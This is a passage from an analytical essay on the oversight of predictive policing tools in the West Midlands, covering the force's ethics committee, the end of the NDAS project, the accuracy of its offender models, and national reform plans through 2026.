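Lord Sharpe's best example was live facial recognition. In 2020 the Court of Appeal had ruled that South Wales Police's use of it was unlawful, and the College of Policing later issued national guidance. He took the ruling and the guidance as a sign that existing law could raise standards without stifling innovation. The correction came only after South Wales Police had used the technology on the public and one man had taken the force to court. Hamwee pointed out that a legal challenge takes determination, emotional energy and money, and that a court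 rules on the case before it and does not evaluate the technology as a whole.

### Local voters or a national law

Lord Sharpe's main argument against a statutory ethics panel was that its powers "could override local decision-making, local accountability and locally elected officials". He had noted the peers' references to West Midlands, and said the government would continue to support non-statutory ethics bodies.

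Malthouse had explained the reasoning for this in January. If Lancashire Police wanted software to predict who was likely to commit murder, he said, it would not necessarily tell him but would tell its elected PCC. Local voters could remove a PCC who they thought had approved something dangerous.

This is a reasonable objection to a panel with a veto, because unelected experts could block a tool that both the chief constable and the PCC wanted. Whether that would be a good thing depends partly on how much one trusts PCCs to understand the technology. Lord Hunt said they lacked the expertise and, given the turnout at some PCC elections, the authority. Malthouse had conceded that forces varied in their ability to assess technology and had made some "pretty poor" decisions.

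But the objection does not apply to the West Midlands committee, which had no veto, even over the violence model. Its advice gave the elected PCC better information for questioning the police. Hamwee told Lord Sharpe that no ethics body worked by overriding democracy.

Local accountability also works badly for a shared national project like NDAS. Voters in West Yorkshire had no say in choosing the West Midlands PCC, whose ethics committee was examining a model built partly for their force.

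In their reply, the peers focused on other police forces. Baroness Sanderson, a Conservative member of the inquiry, praised West Midlands for seeing the technology's pitfalls as well as its benefits. She said it "feels inevitable" that something would go very wrong at a force without similar protections. According to Hamwee, only a few forces had comparable bodies. A force could avoid this scrutiny by not setting one up, and the forces that most need it may be the least likely to volunteer.

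Sanderson's argument is persuasive about the gap, but it may overstate how much protection the West Midlands model would give elsewhere. A less willing force could copy the committee's terms of reference and still withhold the important documents or ignore the advice. Oswald made much the same point about her own committee in June 2022, saying that it could not commission research or begin its own investigations, and that it existed because the force's culture supported it. She compared it to the prime minister's adviser on ministers' conduct, a post that also had no basis in law and had just fallen vacant, with no certainty that anyone would fill it.

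Parliament could give ethics committees a basis in law without giving them a veto. It could require every force to consult a committee before using a predictive tool, give the committee the documents it asked for, and publish reasons for rejecting its advice. This would address most of Sanderson's worry. Lord Sharpe's warning about overriding elected officials would not apply, because the chief constable and the PCC would still make the decision.

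## Did the oversight work, and what followed, 2022 to 2026

The case for copying the West Midlands committee, with or without a new law, depends on whether it improved what the police did. Two studies have examined this, and Oswald led both while chairing the committee.

Oswald's 2022 article drew on the published minutes for the 18 projects the committee reviewed between April 2019 and September 2020. Thirteen of the projects came from the lab, four from NDAS and one, a facial recognition pilot, from the Home Office. The minutes are a good record of members' concerns, such as what officers would do with a model's output, but a much weaker record of what happened next. The committee could review only what the police gave it. It had not yet been able to monitor any tool in live use and had no means of auditing whether the force followed its advice.

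Oswald still concluded that the committee had put useful pressure on the force. But it is often unclear from the minutes whether that pressure changed a decision. In one project, the lab hoped to predict violence from reports of community tension, found that it could not link the two, and dropped the idea itself. The committee praised the decision, but the lab might well have made it without the committee's oversight.

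In *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*, Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024) assessed whether the oversight had worked. They interviewed ten committee members, six people from the lab and the police, and ten community representatives who had no part in the committee's work. They also reviewed documents and examined two of the lab's tools.

Two of the study's eight researchers sat on the committee. Researchers with no direct link to it chose the interviewees from the committee and the lab and analysed the interviews, which gives the study some independence. But one of the two committee members helped with recruitment, data collection and settling the themes, and one did much of the final writing. The PCC's office also helped to find participants. The researchers disclose all this and call the study preliminary. It is more informative than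 the minutes alone but is not an outside evaluation.

### What the committee changed

Most interviewees thought the committee provided real scrutiny. One police interviewee could recall many recommendations they had acted on and none they had ignored. Lab staff said they warned colleagues with weak proposals about how the committee would respond. This influence is easy to miss because proposals that never reach a meeting don't appear in the minutes.

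People who have volunteered for a committee for years have reason to believe it matters, so a complaint from the police side is more convincing evidence that it had influence. One interviewee objected that the lab had built products that were not in use because staff were waiting for permission from a body with no power to give it. This person said the committee was there to offer challenging advice and that its members "do not make decisions".

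Others were less sure. One committee member said the lab sometimes made revisions that didn't address the problem members had raised. Another had the impression that the committee made a difference but could not see it. The lab was frustrated that the committee asked for data from outside the police that the lab didn't have, and that it sometimes chose one of its standard outcomes without explaining why.

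Some police interviewees also thought members strayed into operational decisions that belonged to the chief constable, such as whether the police should use drones at all. Members answered that they could not judge a tool without knowing what officers would do with it. The members have the better argument, since advice on a decision doesn't take the decision away from the chief constable. The interviewee who complained about permission partly agreed with them and wanted the committee to spend less time on data science and more on asking officers why they needed a tool.

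The arrangement was weakest at follow-up after meetings. The committee had a tracker for projects, but members found it inadequate, and no rule required a project to return to the committee once officers were using it. One member worried about projects that seemed to have stalled: "there's the tiny chance they're progressing and no one's telling us". Outsiders could not look up whether the force had followed the advice on a given project. Oswald and colleagues recommended keeping a record of each project, the advice and its effect, and making it public where appropriate. They also recommended agreed triggers for bringing tools already in use back to the committee.

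### Whose views were missing

Most of the community representatives had not heard of the committee or did not know what it did. One said of its online minutes, "I'd be surprised if you'd spoken to anybody who's read those". The representatives came mainly from groups that campaign for inclusion and equality, so the general public probably knows even less. Publication has helped researchers, journalists and peers follow the committee's work, but it has done little for the people the models assess.

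Committee members accepted that some voices were missing and said they had struggled to recruit more diverse members. Some representatives were wary of being asked to work unpaid, or had sat on other panels where they felt nothing changed. They also feared they would struggle in technical discussions. Committee and lab members thought this mattered less, because they wanted community members for their experience of local life. But including community members may not be enough, since research on medical ethics committees, which the study cites, has found that lay members can feel outnumbered by experts.

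### The IOM model

The lab's IOM model is the best test of the committee's influence, because the committee followed it for years. The model is for local offender management units, the police teams that supervise repeat offenders. It forecasts high-harm crime over the next two years and gives each offender a harm score, based on how recent, frequent and serious their crimes have been, as well as on drug misuse and police intelligence.

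Committee members asked early on whether the inputs could indirectly reveal ethnicity. The lab ran a statistical test and reported that they could not. In one clear case, the committee's advice improved the model. Members objected to the use of stop and search records where officers had found nothing, and the lab removed those records. The briefing papers confirm this change, and a police interviewee said that removing data of this kind had not made the model less accurate.

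It is less clear who decided to exclude data on people who were only suspects. One committee member recalled advising the lab to use only data on people whom police had charged. But Oswald and colleagues checked the papers and found that the model had apparently never included people who were only suspects. A lab interviewee remembered the restriction as an ethical choice. The member may have credited the committee with a decision the lab had already made. A public record of the committee's advice and the lab's responses would have settled the question.

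By March 2022, the lab was trying out the tool with units in Dudley and Birmingham West, and a PhD student was to collect officers' views. The committee wanted a broader evaluation and asked to see the project again in six months, according to the West Midlands PCC. The project came back that November with one internal and one external evaluation.

Oswald and colleagues report results for September 2021 to April 2022. The model's predictions were right 92% of the time (accuracy). It identified 75% of the people who went on to commit high-harm crime (sensitivity) and correctly ruled out 93% of those who did not (specificity). But only 38% of the people it flagged went on to commit such crime (precision), a lower share than in the first tests.

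These four figures are consistent only if about 5.4% of the offenders went on to commit high-harm crime. The approximate numbers per 1,000 offenders are as follows.

| | Went on to high-harm crime | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 41 | 66 | 107 |
| Not flagged | 13 | 880 | 893 |
| Total | 54 | 946 | 1,000 |

The lab had particularly wanted high specificity, to avoid labelling people wrongly, and the committee had praised this in 2019. But most of the people flagged were still false positives, because the 7% wrongly flagged came from a much larger group than the 75% correctly flagged. Accuracy is an even less helpful measure, because a model that predicted that nobody would commit a high-harm crime would be right about 95% of the time, compared with 92% for the real model.

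The redesigned violence model's best precision was also 38% when the committee advised rejecting it. Yet the minutes record no comment from the committee on the fall in the IOM model's precision. The committee should at least have asked about it, though there are reasons to treat the two models differently. The IOM model covers offenders whom the police already know well, so a flag may change less for them, and early results from a rebuild in 2022 showed much better precision. Oswald and colleagues suggest that the committee did not comment because members find it hard to interpret changes in such figures.

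They also suggest that, if precision stayed low, the force should use the model only to identify people who were unlikely to turn to high-harm crime. Only about 1.5% of the unflagged people in the table turned to such crime, but they made up a quarter of all those who went on to do serious harm, so officers would need to avoid assuming that a low score meant no risk.

Offender managers made little use of the forecast, though it may have helped in borderline cases. Their limited use of it limits both the harm that false positives could have done and the benefit. Officers were unhappy that many people they expected to see in the tool were missing. The internal evaluation recommended adding suspect data, on the grounds that offender managers already used such data and that adding it would help them step in earlier.

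The committee was still debating this in June 2024. Members worried about the presumption of innocence and a large rise in the number of people flagged as high risk, and asked for assurances about when the tool might flag someone on suspicion alone. The lab proposed using the data in the harm score, which could still move someone up a police priority list because of an accusation that never led to a charge.

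In December 2025, West Midlands Police answered a freedom of information request by listing the four machine learning models it was using to make predictions. Two forecast where knife crime and vehicle theft are likely, one forecasts seasonal changes in crime, and one concerns stalking. The IOM model is not on the list, and the force did not explain why. The force may have dropped it or may still have been testing it.

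### The end of NDAS

NDAS lasted about two years longer than its violence model. A presentation by Tite and Dhensa set out a phase of work, running to March 2022, in which NDAS would deploy tools for modern slavery, violent crime and organised exploitation and bring in more police forces.

In March 2022 Superintendent Matthew Tite, then responsible for NDAS, told the committee that its Home Office funding, which came a year at a time, was due to end on the 31st. NDAS had expected to draw on a national dataset but could not, and collecting data from each force separately was slow and expensive. The Home Office did not want to commit more money to data analytics until it knew what each of several overlapping projects was delivering. Tite was asking for another three to six months of funding to hand the work over.

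The committee had advised rejecting one of NDAS's models, but West Midlands PCC recorded that members now warned forces could lose tools already supporting live investigations, along with what the team had learned about ethics over three years. Members also thought it too early to write off the investment. A draft evaluation of the modern slavery tool had praised its ethical preparation but found that West Yorkshire Police wanted the software to fit their work better. Officers there were not confident that they could explain the tool in court.

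The end of the NDAS project is poorly documented. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 06.07.22* (2022) still lists an NDAS lead officer as present, but by that November the committee's minutes described the project as having stopped. Neither the Home Office nor the force appears to have published a closing report, although the government had put at least £9.5 million into the project.

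A later disclosure, West Midlands Police's *Data Protection Impact Assessments (341A/23)*, raised another doubt. When asked for NDAS's impact assessments, the force released a redacted data protection assessment but said it had no equality impact assessments, which examine how a project might affect groups protected by equality law. NDAS may have tested for bias in other ways, but the committee had been asking about discrimination since 2019, and a formal assessment was an obvious way to answer.

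### A new name and a wider remit

The 2024 study led to some changes. In December 2024, the force and the PCC's office told the committee that they wanted to give its advice a formal place in their governance and to widen the range of projects it saw. They also proposed calling it a panel, because "committee" suggested a body that made decisions. Members worried that the new name would hide its focus on data, and that more work would make their advice superficial. By March 2025 it was called the Ethics Panel, and its full title later became the Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel.

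The worry about workload was reasonable. According to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Panel* (2025), the March meeting covered an image database, duplicate police records and patrol routes, and five of the ten panel members sent apologies.

The panel also began publishing an annual report on its work, as the study had recommended. The *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* gives one good example of the panel's influence. The force was introducing an AI chatbot to answer calls to 101, the police non-emergency number, and did not explicitly tell callers that they were speaking to a machine. Panel members said it should, and the force made the change.

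But the annual report does not provide the project-by-project record called for in the study. It quotes the study's praise without mentioning that the panel's chair had led the research, and it omits the findings on community representation and tracking advice.

The stalking model shows why tracking still matters. It estimates how likely someone with a history of stalking or harassment is to commit high-harm crimes, and a similar model estimates how likely victims are to suffer them. The lab wanted it to help prioritise cases for the meetings where police and other agencies plan how to protect people at high risk of domestic abuse.

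In December 2024 the lab reported a precision of 54%, the same figure that committee members had found very low when NDAS claimed it for the violence model. This time the committee concentrated on how the model would work in practice. West Midlands PCC recorded that the committee thought it too early to judge and asked to see the model again after a structured evaluation. A year later the force listed the model as in use. The lab may have brought it back to the committee in the meantime, but the annual report records only that members had asked for its return.

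The panel also still depends on the people in charge. Oswald and colleagues concluded that a committee like this succeeds only if the chief constable and the PCC visibly support it. Tom McNeil, who had helped create the panel, had left by June 2024, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 12.06.2024* (2024). The force's leadership later changed too. An internal audit for the commissioner noted that the police inspectorate and the Commons Home Affairs Committee had reported a series of failings over a football match between Aston Villa and Maccabi Tel Aviv in November 2025. An acting chief constable responded to the MPs' report.

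### Amnesty's call for a ban

Some campaigners thought a better committee would not be enough. In late 2024 Amnesty International wrote to the force about predictive analysis and AI, calling for a ban. In early 2025 it published a report on predictive policing that discussed West Midlands Police throughout and criticised the panel.

The force had declined Amnesty's invitation to comment because it did not want to give the report credibility, and it advised the panel not to reply either. At the March 2025 meeting, people questioned how robust Amnesty's methods were. One panel member wanted to respond, arguing that the debate about predictive policing should take place in public.

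That member was right. If Amnesty's methods were poor, the force could have explained why in a published reply. Its silence also conflicted with the openness that had earned the committee its reputation.

At the same meeting, the lab partly answered the worry that forecasts can appear to confirm themselves. Its presenter, describing a system for planning patrols around hotspots, said that the hotspots closely matched where the public called for help, so extra officers were not the main reason these places appeared to have more crime. This is a reasonable defence of hotspot maps, although some communities may call the police less than others. It is a much weaker defence of models that score individuals, because many of their inputs, such as charges and intelligence reports, come from the police themselves.

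A ban would settle whether the police should act on risk scores at all, a question outside the panel's remit. But a ban on all predictive tools would presumably cover the stalking model, and officers would still have to decide which victims to protect first. Their existing method relies on a set of risk questions that the lab called largely unscientific. The case for a ban is therefore stronger where a score can lead to coercion than where it is used to decide who gets help, provided the police can keep the two uses separate.

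### The national plans

In January 2026 the government returned to the idea of shared police data in a white paper on police reform. It proposed a National Data Integration and Exploitation Service, which would give officers in any force access to national datasets. This is close to what NDAS had lacked. Jacques (2026), in *Bridging the gap between force data to ‘better join the dots’*, reported that analytical tools could connect to the service once they had been "proven to be safe, reliable and compliant". The reform plans also include a national AI centre for policing.

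A national service could spare forces the expense of each building the same tool, and one good test could protect them all. But it would also spread mistakes further. If NDAS had supplied its first violence model through such a service, the coding flaw could have reached every force that used it. So it matters who decides that a tool is safe and whether they are independent of its builders. That is why the peers had wanted a certifier with a basis in law.

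The future of local oversight is less certain because the government plans to abolish PCCs. The West Midlands panel relies on the PCC's office for its secretariat and has no budget or legal existence of its own. It avoided an earlier disruption in 2024, when the PCC won a legal challenge that stopped the office from merging with the regional mayor's. If abolition goes ahead, whoever takes over the PCC's work will have to decide whether to keep the panel, since no law requires it to exist.
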